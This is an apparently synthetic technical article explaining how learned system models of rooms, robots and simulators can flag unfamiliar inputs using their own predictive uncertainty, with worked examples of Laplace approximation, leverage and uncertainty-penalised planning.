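# Detecting when a learned system model is out of its depth, using its own uncertainty instead of true outputs

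## System models, unfamiliar inputs and missing outputs

A system model is a set of equations, learned from recorded inputs and outputs, that predicts how a physical or simulated system will respond to a new input sequence. Engineers fit such models to electronic circuits, aircraft wings and buildings, and use them to plan control actions or to replace a slow simulator. The true output is what the real system, or the trusted simulator that the model imitates, returns for the same input. A system model returns a prediction for any input, even one that is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, and the prediction alone doesn't show whether it is a guess. One remedy is to compute the uncertainty of each prediction and flag those with large uncertainty. Such a detector is output-free, meaning that it computes its score for an input without using the true output.

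### A heated room

Take a room with a radiator and a thermometer, and divide time into steps of a quarter of an hour, numbered k. The input u(k) gathers the outdoor temperature, the sunshine and the heating power during step k. The state x(k) holds what the room carries over from one step to the next, roughly the temperatures of its air and walls. The output y(k) is the thermometer reading. Two equations make up the model:

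x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = G(x(k))

F turns the present state and input into the next state, and G turns a state into an output. In *Neural State-Space Models*, Forgione and Piga (2023) use small neural networks for both functions and treat the measured output as G(x(k)) plus random noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings* (2025) models room temperatures with linear versions of F and G.

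A toy room with invented figures needs only one state, its temperature:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.01 · (T(k) − x(k)) + 0.5 · h(k)

T(k) is the outdoor temperature and h(k) is the heating power, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). With 20 °C inside, 0 °C outside and the heating off, the room cools by 0.2 °C in one step. Learning the model means finding the two constants that bring the predicted readings closest to the recorded ones, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. In a neural network, the values to find are hundreds or millions of weights.

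In one-step prediction, the model receives the latest thermometer reading before each step. In a rollout, it receives no readings after the start and works from its own earlier predictions; *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) calls the result free-run output. Suppose a model of the toy room makes each one-step prediction 0.05 °C too warm. The error stays at 0.05 °C if the model receives a reading every 15 minutes, but grows to about 1.7 °C over a ten-hour night without readings.

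A good one-step score is weak evidence that a model will do well in a rollout, where it runs on its own predictions. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, note that even a very simple linear model often predicts one step ahead well if the samples come fast enough, while a model that must run on inputs alone is much harder to get right. In *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020), three models of a vibrating system had mean squared errors near 0.00006 one step ahead and near 0.001 in rollouts, about 16 or 17 times as large. *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks* (2024) describes the rollout as the most rigorous test and uses no other.

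### Why a network returns a number for every input

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, passes the sums through a fixed function such as the hyperbolic tangent, and repeats these steps. These operations work for any real number, so the network produces an output for an outdoor temperature of −60 °C, or even 400 °C, just as it does for 5 °C. No step compares the input with the training data, which affect the output only through the weights.

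Those weights fit the system only where recordings exist. Schoukens and Ljung explain that a few points are enough to fix a flat plane, but nobody can tell anything about a complicated surface outside the region where the data sampled it. Outside that region, the network's prediction depends on its construction. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out for large inputs, so a prediction far from the data either levels off or follows whatever straight-line term the designer added. That prediction looks as precise as any other and has no error bar. Forgione and Piga warn that such models "may quietly produce off-target, possibly dangerous predictions".

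In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a simulated house. They trained one model on a year in which an ordinary controller aimed for 22 °C, and another on a year in which the heating ramped up and down between off and full power. They then started the house at a range of indoor temperatures, applied heating levels from off to full, and compared the models' predictions for fifteen minutes later with the simulator's values. The first model got the direction of the temperature change right in 76% of cases, and the second in 96%. Models trained under ordinary control often predicted values typical of their training data, so their errors looked like normal room temperatures and were hard to spot. The reported scores come from one house on one February night, though Koch and colleagues saw similar patterns at other times of year.

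### Colder nights and open windows

Suppose the recordings cover outdoor temperatures down to −10 °C and tonight it is −20 °C. The walls still leak heat by the same rule, so the toy room's equation still holds, and at 20 °C with the heating off the room loses 0.4 °C per step. This is an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift. The inputs or states change, but the rule linking them to outputs stays the same.

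Now suppose the night is an ordinary 0 °C, but an open window has raised the constant from 0.01 to 0.05. The room loses 1 °C per step, while the model predicts a loss of 0.2 °C. This is a system change, or concept shift, meaning that the rule linking inputs to outputs has changed, whether or not the inputs have. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) express the difference in probabilities in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. In the room's notation, an input shift changes p(u), the distribution of inputs, but not p(y|u), the distribution of outputs for a given input, whereas a system change alters p(y|u).

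Whether a change counts as a shift in the inputs or a change in the system depends on what the sensors measure. In *Adapting to Change*, Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) fitted networks that predict indoor temperature from past indoor and outdoor temperatures, sunshine and the heating signal. They count the change of seasons as a shift in the inputs and new insulation as a change in the system. New occupants also count as a system change, although the building is physically the same, because the model has no input for people or for the windows they open. If the model also received data from a contact sensor on the window frame, an open window would be an input value, possibly one it had seen in training.

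The two nights also show that being unlike the training data is different from being wrongly predicted. A model with the right constants predicts the −20 °C night perfectly, though no recording resembles it, but fails on the 0 °C night, which looks like a hundred others.

Real models behave in both ways. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021), a room model with built-in physical rules still followed the general trend when heavy heating pushed the temperature past 30 °C, a range its training data covered poorly. Findings on AI weather models conflict. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that AI weather and climate models run cold in today's climate, as if still reflecting training data centred some 25 to 30 years earlier. Yet Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that four AI systems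 that forecast a range of outcomes beat the leading physics-based ensemble on the heat and cold records of 2022 at almost every lead time. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that 9 to 21% of heat records exceeded every member of the forecast ensemble for two AI systems, compared with 39 to 45% for the physics-based system, whose equations apply in the same way beyond a historical record.

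In earlier tests, AI models that issue a single value predicted record-breaking weather poorly. Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that these models are meant to predict the average of the possible futures, which falls short of any extreme that then occurs, even if the model extrapolates well. Their own result also needs careful interpretation, because a record at one place is an unprecedented output, but the global weather state from which the forecast started may have been fairly ordinary.

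Models can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues identify regions of familiar inputs where a model fails because of its structure or training, such as a traffic sign that a detector never properly learned. Raisch and colleagues found summer room temperatures harder to predict than winter ones, even for models that they updated every month for five years. Heating keeps the room near its target temperature in winter, whereas the summer temperature drifts with the weather.

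*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that, for image classifiers, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still reject some that the model handles correctly and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that many detectors test whether a prediction is unconfident when they should test whether the input comes from a different distribution. Which criticism matters depends on what the detector is for. Someone relying on tonight's temperature forecast cares about its error and doesn't need an alarm on an unusual night that the model predicts well.

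### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the system, but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with repeated ruler measurements of a table, each of which is slightly off. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats until it is trained on more of them. In the room, noise in the thermometer readings causes aleatoric uncertainty. The lack of recordings below −10 °C causes epistemic uncertainty, which recordings from one hard winter would resolve.

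Noise can also affect the room itself. A gust through the window frame cools the walls and so affects later temperatures, while a flickering thermometer affects only the reading. Schoukens and Ljung call disturbances like the gust "process noise" and show that they make models considerably harder to fit. Forgione and Piga's equations include only noise in the thermometer reading.

The predictive variance is the variance a model assigns to its predicted output. In Forgione and Piga's method, it is the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part. If the epistemic standard deviation is 0.4 °C and the aleatoric one, from noise, is 0.1 °C, the predictive variance is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 (°C)², a standard deviation of about 0.41 °C. A detector of unfamiliar inputs mainly needs the epistemic part. The aleatoric part, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, is valid only inside the training range, because the model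 learned it from the training data.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector computes a score s for each case, with higher values meaning more suspect, and raises a flag when s reaches a threshold λ. A false alarm is a flag on a case that deserved none, and a miss is a case that deserved a flag but got none. Lowering λ reduces misses but increases false alarms, and no setting removes both if the scores of good and bad cases overlap, as they usually do. When Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it pictures of clothing, some digits had high uncertainty and some clothes had low uncertainty. Hodge and colleagues therefore want numerical requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than a request for "a robust OOD detector".

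Four measures recur in the evidence on such detectors. FIT grades the predictions themselves. With ŷ(k) for the predicted output and ȳ for the mean of the true outputs,

FIT = 100 · (1 − √Σ(y(k) − ŷ(k))² / √Σ(y(k) − ȳ)²) %

FIT is 100% for a perfect prediction, 0% for a model no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for a worse one. If the room temperature varies over a night with a standard deviation of 1 °C and the root-mean-square error is 0.1 °C, FIT is 90%.

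Coverage is the share of true outputs that fall inside the model's intervals, and it is used to check the model's stated uncertainty. Forgione and Piga use intervals of three standard deviations either side of the prediction, which should contain 99.7% of true outputs if the errors follow a bell curve of the stated width. Coverage well below the target means the model is overconfident. High coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from −50 to +50 °C would contain every reading the room ever produced.

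Rank correlation measures whether higher scores go with larger errors. It compares the order of the cases when sorted by score with their order when sorted by error. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For example, if the two orders of five nights differ only in that the last two are swapped, the usual formula (Spearman's) gives 0.9. Because only the order counts, the correlation is the same even if the scores are in the wrong units or too small by a factor of ten.

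AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD case scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, three OOD nights and four familiar ones make twelve pairs. If the OOD night scores higher in eleven of them, AUROC is 0.92. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so it doesn't show where to set one. It also depends on how the tester labels the cases. A detector that doesn't flag strange but well-predicted nights will have a lower AUROC when the label is "unfamiliar" and a higher one when the label is "badly predicted", so an AUROC for one label can't be used for the other.

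### Before, during and after the run

What a detector can use depends on when it has to decide.

| Moment | Available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the input | The model, its training data, past readings, the heating plan and a weather forecast | The actual weather and all later readings |
| During the run, without an output measurement | All of that, plus the heating and weather as they occurred | The room temperature since the last reading |
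| After the output arrives | All of that, plus the new reading | Nothing for this case |

Before applying a heating plan, an operator can run the model on several candidate plans and compare the predictions and their uncertainty. Forgione and Piga designed their surprise index for use at this stage. The index divides the epistemic uncertainty by the size of the predicted output.

During the run, the model receives real inputs instead of forecast ones. A cold snap that the forecast missed now shows up in the outdoor temperature, so an output-free detector can react to it. The open window does not show up in any input if the heating follows a fixed timetable. The model is in a rollout, and each step without a reading adds to its existing error.

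After the output arrives, the operator can compute the residual, the measured output minus the prediction. When the model imitates a simulator, getting that output requires the slow run the model was meant to avoid. In the toy room, the output arrives after a quarter of an hour. The model predicted 19.8 °C and the thermometer reads 19.0 °C, so the residual of −0.8 °C reveals the open window.

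## Why a warning is useful before the true output is known

A warning that doesn't need the true output is useful when someone must decide before that output exists, and its value depends on how it changes the decision. In the heated room, the residual revealed the open window a quarter of an hour late, which does little harm. A robot that topples a tower of blocks also receives the true output promptly, but by then the blocks are already falling. In other cases, getting the output takes a long computation or a laboratory test, or the output is never observed because nobody carries out the plan.

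### Choosing an input to try on a real plant

An engineer can find out how a plant responds to a new input by applying it, but this takes operating time, may cause damage, and gives the answer only after the input has acted. The simplest use of the warning is to reject an input before applying it. The engineer runs the model on each candidate input, discards those whose predictions are too uncertain, and picks the best of the rest.

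If a controller always avoids inputs where the model's epistemic uncertainty is high, the model cannot improve there, because the plant never receives the inputs missing from the recordings. To improve the model, the engineer should collect data on those inputs, a practice called active learning. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's software for learned physics simulators, recommends using the epistemic part of the variance to choose new cases, along with some random sampling to keep the training set representative.

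*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) combines the two uses in a loop called Dyna-SAuR. The loop starts by fitting a model to some initial recordings and training a safety filter inside that model. The filter replaces a risky action with the nearest permitted one. In training, it receives a point for every step on which the state is safe and the prediction is certain, and a large penalty for leaving that region. A controller then learns its task with the filter in place, and its new recordings go into the next version of the model. As the certain region grows, the filter permits more actions.

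Eisele and colleagues tested the loop in simulation, using ten random seeds each for a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal and a two-legged walker. Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with, and at most one per seed on the cart. However, a method with no safety mechanism consistently earned higher returns, and on the walker, which has 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR's performance stopped improving. They think the region where the model is certain expands too slowly in systems with so many variables.

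### Planning through outcomes that never happen

A planner may compare a thousand heating plans for tonight and carry out one. The true outputs of the other 999 never become known, because tonight's weather will not repeat. Reinforcement learning relies even more on plans that are never carried out. It improves a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible. In model-based versions, much of the training takes place in rollouts of a learned model, which researchers call imagined trajectories. In offline versions, the only real data are old recordings, and the policy never runs on the real system during training.

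Without a flag, this search makes model errors worse than random. A planner that looks for the highest predicted reward will find the places where the model errs on the generous side. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a method of the same name that counters this by subtracting a penalty from the reward of each imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the predicted reward, u is the uncertainty about the next state, and λ is a weight, not a threshold. Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and plan B has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalized rewards are 6 and 7.5, so the planner picks B. With λ = 0.2, they are 9.2 and 7.9, so it picks A.

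*MOPO* guarantees that the trained policy does about as well as the best policy that keeps to states of low uncertainty. This guarantee assumes that the uncertainty estimate u never understates the model's error, but a user would want to know whether that is true. Too much caution also hurts performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain expert behaviour.

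*MOReL* (2020) replaced MOPO's graded penalty with a cutoff. A detector classifies state-action pairs as known or unknown, and an unknown pair sends the rollout to HALT, a state with negative reward that the rollout cannot leave. The policy therefore gains nothing from the rewards that the model predicts for unknown pairs. Both the penalty and the cutoff remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for policies that run on real robots. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the usual cap on rollout length and ends a rollout only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold set from the training data.

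A rollout can go wrong through a single step into states the model doesn't know well or through many small errors. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Infoprop, with a stopping rule for each case. At every step, Infoprop computes how much uncertainty about the real next state remains because of the model's limited knowledge. It ends the rollout if this uncertainty exceeds the 99th percentile of the values for recorded data, or if the running total exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile, which is roughly the uncertainty that a hundred very good predictions would accumulate.

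On a simulated one-legged hopper, these rules allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, while two earlier methods used at most 10 or 11, and the imagined data stayed closer to the real data. Policies trained this way matched or beat the better of the two earlier methods on several simulated tasks. These gains may not come from the flag alone, because Infoprop also removes some of the model's error from each prediction before passing it on. Learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid, where Frauenknecht and colleagues mainly suspect overfitting by the learning algorithm rather than poor rollouts.

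### Vetoing an action

A flag also makes it possible to intervene while a robot is working. Here the system model is a world model, which an agent uses to predict the results of its actions, often from images. The robot's cameras would show the result of an action almost at once, but that is too late to prevent a mistake such as dropping a block.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows why an ordinary safety filter built on a world model can miss dangers. In one example, the training images never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden rectangle. When the car entered the rectangle in a rollout, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe spot elsewhere, so a filter relying on that prediction would have let the car proceed.

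Their filter, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure in its own right, on a par with a toppled block. Its uncertainty score u is the disagreement among several networks that predict the next state, with the noise they expect taken out. Runs held back from training fix the threshold ε. Inside the world model, Seo and colleagues then train a fallback policy and a safety value, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as well as it can from now on. When the robot runs, the filter works as follows:

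1. The task policy or a human operator proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts the next state, and the networks supply u.
3. If u is at most ε and the safety value is high enough, the robot carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the fallback policy supplies a different action.
5. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and requests human help.

The halt in step 5 is an extension that Seo and colleagues demonstrated on altered scenes. The robot carried on when the target block had a new colour, and halted when the images differed greatly from the training images.

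In their main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. They trained the world model on 3,000 runs and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. Runs that timed out counted as neither successes nor failures.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only, no uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
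| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe variant, noise not separated | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe variant, largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |

UNISafe halved the failures and also raised the success rate. The variant that did not separate noise from ignorance would look better if only failures were counted, since it had slightly fewer than UNISafe, but it blocked so much that the arm succeeded less often than with no filter. The last variant uses as its score the largest noise that any network in the ensemble predicts, which Seo and colleagues trace to MOPO. It intervened about as often as UNISafe, but more runs failed, which suggests that many of its interventions were badly timed.

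Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 sequences of Jenga moves that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignores uncertainty. This is strong evidence that the flag catches dangerous moves, but the replays don't measure how often UNISafe would block a harmless game, because every sequence had ended in collapse.

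The warning also helps less when the recordings already cover the danger. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues added varying numbers of random drives, some of them unsafe, to the 1,000 expert drives in the training data. They scored each filter by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states it classified correctly. With no random drives, UNISafe scored 0.84 and the filter without uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than guessing. With 500 or more random drives, both scored 0.97.

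### What false vetoes cost

Wrongly blocking one safe action does little harm if the robot takes another route, but doing so repeatedly can stop the robot altogether. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a ball steered through a simulated maze with a movable obstacle. Their filters are classifiers trained on examples of safe and unsafe actions. They do not use uncertainty, but needlessly blocking an action has the same effect on the task either way. Whenever a filter blocked an action, the ball braked. The researchers set all three filters to let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

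Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, and the ball touched a wall in 37% of episodes. Two of the filters reduced wall contact to at most 1% of episodes, but they rejected 30% and 32% of safe actions in recorded data, and the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals with them. The third filter rejected 19% of those safe actions. With it, the planner still reached 72% of the goals, and the ball touched a wall in 6% of episodes.

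The difference arose because the first two filters worked from a summary of the camera image that had lost almost all trace of the obstacle. They could not distinguish a scene where an action was safe from one where it was dangerous, so they could block the dangerous action only by blocking the safe one too. Uncertainty scores have the same limitation when harmless and harmful inputs receive the same score.

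An output-free detector can also reduce excess caution. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, built a filter that rates each action by its worst plausible outcome, because friction and mass vary in ways the cameras can't measure. An unrestricted search for the worst outcome finds impossible ones, such as a block falling in a way no real block could, so they used an OOD detector to exclude imagined states unlike the training data. In a simulated task in which an arm slides one block onto another, the success rate was 44% with no filter, 73% with the restricted search and 0% with the unrestricted one. Accidents still occurred in 43% of runs with the unrestricted search, compared with 19% with the restricted one.

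### Replacing a slow simulator

When a learned model stands in for a slow but trusted engineering simulator, the true output for a design is known only after the simulator has run. If uncertain predictions are flagged, the engineer can run the learned model on every design, run the simulator only on the flagged ones, and keep the model's predictions for the rest. The simulator's results can then be added to the training data.

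Suppose the solver takes ten hours per design and there are 1,000 designs. Solving them all takes 10,000 hours, but if the flag marks 5% of them, solving only those takes 500 hours. A false alarm wastes ten hours of computing but still yields a correct answer, whereas a miss leaves a wrong number in the comparison. Designers can therefore tolerate many more false alarms than a robot can in the middle of a task.

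One solver run is usually enough to find the true output. NVIDIA points out that a standard steady airflow simulation contains no noise, so the same car shape always gives the same result. By contrast, a trial on a real plant gives only one noisy measurement.

The flag can also apply to part of a prediction. NVIDIA trained a model of the air pressure on car bodies using only fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, then applied it to other shapes. The uncertainty stayed close to its usual level for a notchback, the most similar shape, and was highest on the long roof and tailgate of an estate car. An engineer could accept the notchback prediction and run the solver for the estate. The example maps only uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the errors were largest in the same places.

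### Running without an output sensor

In the fourth situation, the system is already running and its output is hard to obtain. A landlord might remove the room's thermometer after a month of recording, and the true temperature would then be unknown unless someone installed a new sensor. A factory might wait four hours for a laboratory to measure a product's purity, or have to destroy an item to test its strength. A detector based on residuals has to wait for a measurement, but the model's uncertainty is available at every step.

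The factory can then use the flag to choose which batches to measure. If the laboratory can test six batches a day, the factory can send it the most uncertain ones, and hold those batches or run at a cautious setting until the results arrive. It should also test a few unflagged batches at random to find out whether the flag is missing bad ones.

An alert is of little use to an operator who doesn't know how to respond. Hodge and colleagues therefore put the response in the deployment plan, which should state what to do immediately, how to assess the alert's effect, and how to correct its cause.

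### Can a missing flag give false assurance?

A detector that fails at the critical moment may be worse than none, because people who trust it may stop checking for themselves. NVIDIA warns that the disagreement within an ensemble can stay small even on inputs that were not in the training data. With dropout, another common way to estimate uncertainty, forgetting one software setting makes the reported uncertainty exactly zero for every input, without an error message.

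Statistical calibration doesn't remove the danger either. In the block-pulling test, Seo and colleagues set the threshold so that, with at least 95% probability, a new run of a familiar kind would have at least 95% of its steps below it. This limits false vetoes but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar steps the filter will catch, because the calibration data contained none.

Seo and colleagues accept that their filter can't guarantee safety. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar state and meets no unknown disturbance, and they have it halt when even the fallback action is uncertain. In their experiments, the robot failed more often when it used the same world model without the flag. That comparison is fair for a robot that otherwise behaves the same way, but it can't settle the objection that people might become less careful.

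NVIDIA responds to this objection by recommending several checks that fail in different ways. One screens the input before the model runs, another tests whether the prediction obeys the governing equations, and a third uses the model's uncertainty. NVIDIA also advises testing the uncertainty on unfamiliar cases with known outputs before relying on it. A flag is a good reason to stop, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the prediction is right. These measures therefore answer the objection only if the other checks stay in place when no flag appears.

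## Computing the uncertainty of a predicted output sequence

Many settings of a network's weights fit the recordings almost as well as the one that training found. The more their predictions for a new input differ, the more the network's prediction depends on which setting training found rather than on the recordings. Forgione and Piga calculate the size of this disagreement with a formula that needs only one trained network.

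### Which weights fit the recordings

Let θ be the list of all weights. Running the equations F and G over the recorded inputs with weights θ gives the predicted outputs ŷ(k). The method assumes that each measured output y(k) is ŷ(k) plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance 1/β. It also assumes a prior, the distribution of the weights before any data arrive, in which each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/τ. β and τ are precisions (inverse variances), so the standard deviation of the noise is 1/√β. The paper misprints this as 1/β, but its noise standard deviation of 0.005 V corresponds to β = 40,000, not 200.

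Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the recorded outputs given the weights. The result, up to a constant factor, is the posterior, the distribution of the weights after seeing the data. Its negative logarithm is

L(θ) = (β/2) · Σ (y(k) − ŷ(k))² + (τ/2) · Σ θᵢ² + constant

The first sum penalizes a poor fit and the second penalizes large weights. The best-fit weights θ̂ minimize L, so they are the most probable weights under the posterior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights searches for the same minimum, so the uncertainty calculation can begin once training ends.

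Because ŷ depends on the weights in a complicated way, the posterior has no usable formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. Close to its minimum, L has roughly the shape of a bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ · (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and it describes how sharply L curves in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope of L is zero at its minimum, θ̂. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so under this quadratic approximation it is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The variance is small in directions where L curves sharply, because a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, and large in flat directions, where the weights can change a lot with little effect on the fit.

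Differentiating L twice gives

H = τI + β · Σ g(k) g(k)ᵀ + β · Σ (ŷ(k) − y(k)) · ∂²ŷ(k)/∂θ²

Here I is the identity matrix, and g(k) is the gradient of the predicted output at step k, a column that lists how fast ŷ(k) changes with each weight. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops the last sum, which leaves the covariance P of the weights:

P⁻¹ = τI + β · Σ g(k) g(k)ᵀ

Each recorded step adds a term to P⁻¹, which reduces the variance along that step's gradient. The variance stays at its prior value, 1/τ, in any direction orthogonal to every recorded gradient.

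### How far the prediction could move

For a new input sequence u\*, the trained model predicts outputs ŷ\*(k). Forgione and Piga find out how much other weights would change them by replacing the model with its tangent at θ̂:

ŷ\*(θ) ≈ ŷ\*(θ̂) + J (θ − θ̂)

J has one row per time step, containing the gradient of that step's predicted output. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so the new outputs have the covariance

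J P Jᵀ + I/β

At a single step k, the predictive variance is g\*(k)ᵀ P g\*(k) + 1/β. The first term is epistemic and shrinks with P as recordings accumulate, while the second is aleatoric and stays constant.

The new inputs and the trained weights determine J, the training data determine P, and β is fixed beforehand, so the calculation does not use any true output of the new case.

The surprise index sums the epistemic standard deviation over the sequence and compares it with the size of the prediction:

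s(u\*) = 100 · Σ √(J P Jᵀ)ₖₖ / Σ |ŷ\*(k)| %

The subscript kk picks the k-th entry on the matrix's diagonal. The numerator doesn't directly include noise, so a noisy sensor alone doesn't make an input look unfamiliar. Summing before dividing keeps the index from becoming very large when the output briefly crosses zero, though it will still be high for a sequence whose outputs are small throughout. The index also depends on the zero point of the output scale. An uncertainty of 0.2 °C is 1% of a room temperature of 20 °C, but 0.07% of the same temperature in kelvin.

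### A cubic curve with two weights

A model without a state shows the whole calculation. Let

y = a·u + b·u³

with weights a and b. The training data consist of 50 measurements at u = 0.5 and 50 at u = 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so β = 100. Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and b = −0.1, and the prior is weak enough to ignore. The gradient is g = (u, u³), which equals (0.5, 0.125) at the first input and (1, 1) at the second. Then

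Σ g gᵀ = [62.5, 53.125; 53.125, 50.781]

P = 0.01 · (Σ g gᵀ)⁻¹ = [0.00144, −0.00151; −0.00151, 0.00178]

with semicolons separating the rows. The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard deviations of the weights, 0.038 for a and 0.042 for b. The negative entries mean that if a is too high, b is probably too low. Near u = 1 those two errors largely cancel.

| | u = 1 (in the data) | u = 2 (beyond the data) |
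|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | (1, 1) | (2, 8) |
| Predicted output | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Epistemic variance gᵀPg | 0.0002 | 0.0712 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.014 | 0.267 |
| Share of the prediction | 1.6% | 22% |
| Standard deviation including noise | 0.101 | 0.285 |

The fifth row is the surprise index of a single-step sequence. A sequence of both inputs has an index of (0.014 + 0.267) / (0.9 + 1.2), or 13%.

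The jump at u = 2 occurs because the prediction there magnifies small errors in the average measurements. With two weights and two distinct inputs, the fitted curve passes through the average measurement at each input, and each average has a standard deviation of 0.1/√50 = 0.014. The curve's value at u = 2 is ten times the average at u = 1 minus sixteen times the average at u = 0.5. The formula includes errors in a and b but not in the choice of a cubic, so the 0.267 would be the same if the true curve also had a fifth-power term.

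### Leverage and the choice of experiments

Statisticians know the epistemic term from linear regression. With a negligible prior, the epistemic variance is the noise variance 1/β multiplied by

h = g\*ᵀ (Σ g gᵀ)⁻¹ g\*

which is the leverage of the new point. Leverage measures how far a point lies from the training data, allowing for how widely those data spread in each direction. The leverages of the training points always add up to the number of weights. In the cubic example, each of the 100 points has a leverage of 0.02, for a total of 2. No training point can have a leverage above 1, but the new point at u = 2 has 7.12, so ignorance of the weights adds about seven times as much variance there as the noise does.

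Near its trained weights, a neural network can be approximated by a model that is linear in those weights. *On the adaptation of recurrent neural networks for system identification* (Forgione, Muni and colleagues, 2022) uses the gradients of a trained network as regressors in an ordinary linear regression, which corrects the network after the system has changed. The predictive covariance in that paper has the same leverage form, with the prior added. Two inputs are close in this sense if a change in the weights would move their predictions in similar ways, even if the inputs look different.

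Classical experiment design uses the same matrix to choose inputs before measuring anything. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of P⁻¹, which minimizes the volume of the region where the weights plausibly lie. In the cubic example, moving the 50 measurements from u = 0.5 to u = 2 multiplies the determinant by 256 and reduces the standard deviation at u = 2 from 0.267 to 0.014.

An engineer can also calculate what one more measurement would achieve. Olucha, Das and Tóth (2026), in *Learning Surrogate LPV State-Space Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, build up P one data point at a time, starting from the prior covariance. For a single output, their update is

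P_new = P − P g gᵀ P / (1/β + gᵀ P g)

The update avoids inverting P⁻¹ directly, which becomes numerically unreliable as the data grow. It doesn't use the measured output, so a measurement's effect on the uncertainty is known before the measurement is taken. One extra measurement at u = 2 would reduce the standard deviation there from 0.267 to 0.094, while one at u = 1 would reduce it only to 0.266.

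The best next measurement for a D-optimal design is the one with the largest gᵀPg, because each new point multiplies the determinant of P⁻¹ by 1 + β gᵀPg. This is the mathematical basis for active learning. Forgione and Piga suggest using the surprise index to choose informative training inputs.

Unlike the cubic's gradients, a neural network's gradients depend on its weights, so the best next input changes as the fit improves. An experiment planned entirely in advance can't adjust for this. *Online design of experiments by active learning* (2025) therefore chooses inputs while the experiment runs. After each output arrives, a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates step by step, revises the model's weights. The model can be linear or a recurrent network.

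In *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) compute the predictive distribution from the same determinant, without first computing a distribution over the weights. They add the model's own prediction to the data as if it were a measurement, refit, and compute how much the fit and the determinant change. In the cubic example, refitting does not change a and b, because the added point lies exactly on the fitted curve. The determinant grows by a factor of 1.02 for a point at u = 1 and 8.12 for one at u = 2. Multiplying these factors by the noise variance of 0.01 gives 0.0102 and 0.0812, the same predictive variances as before. The two methods can differ for neural networks, and Rodemann and colleagues report better-calibrated predictions than classical Laplace methods across a range of regression tasks.

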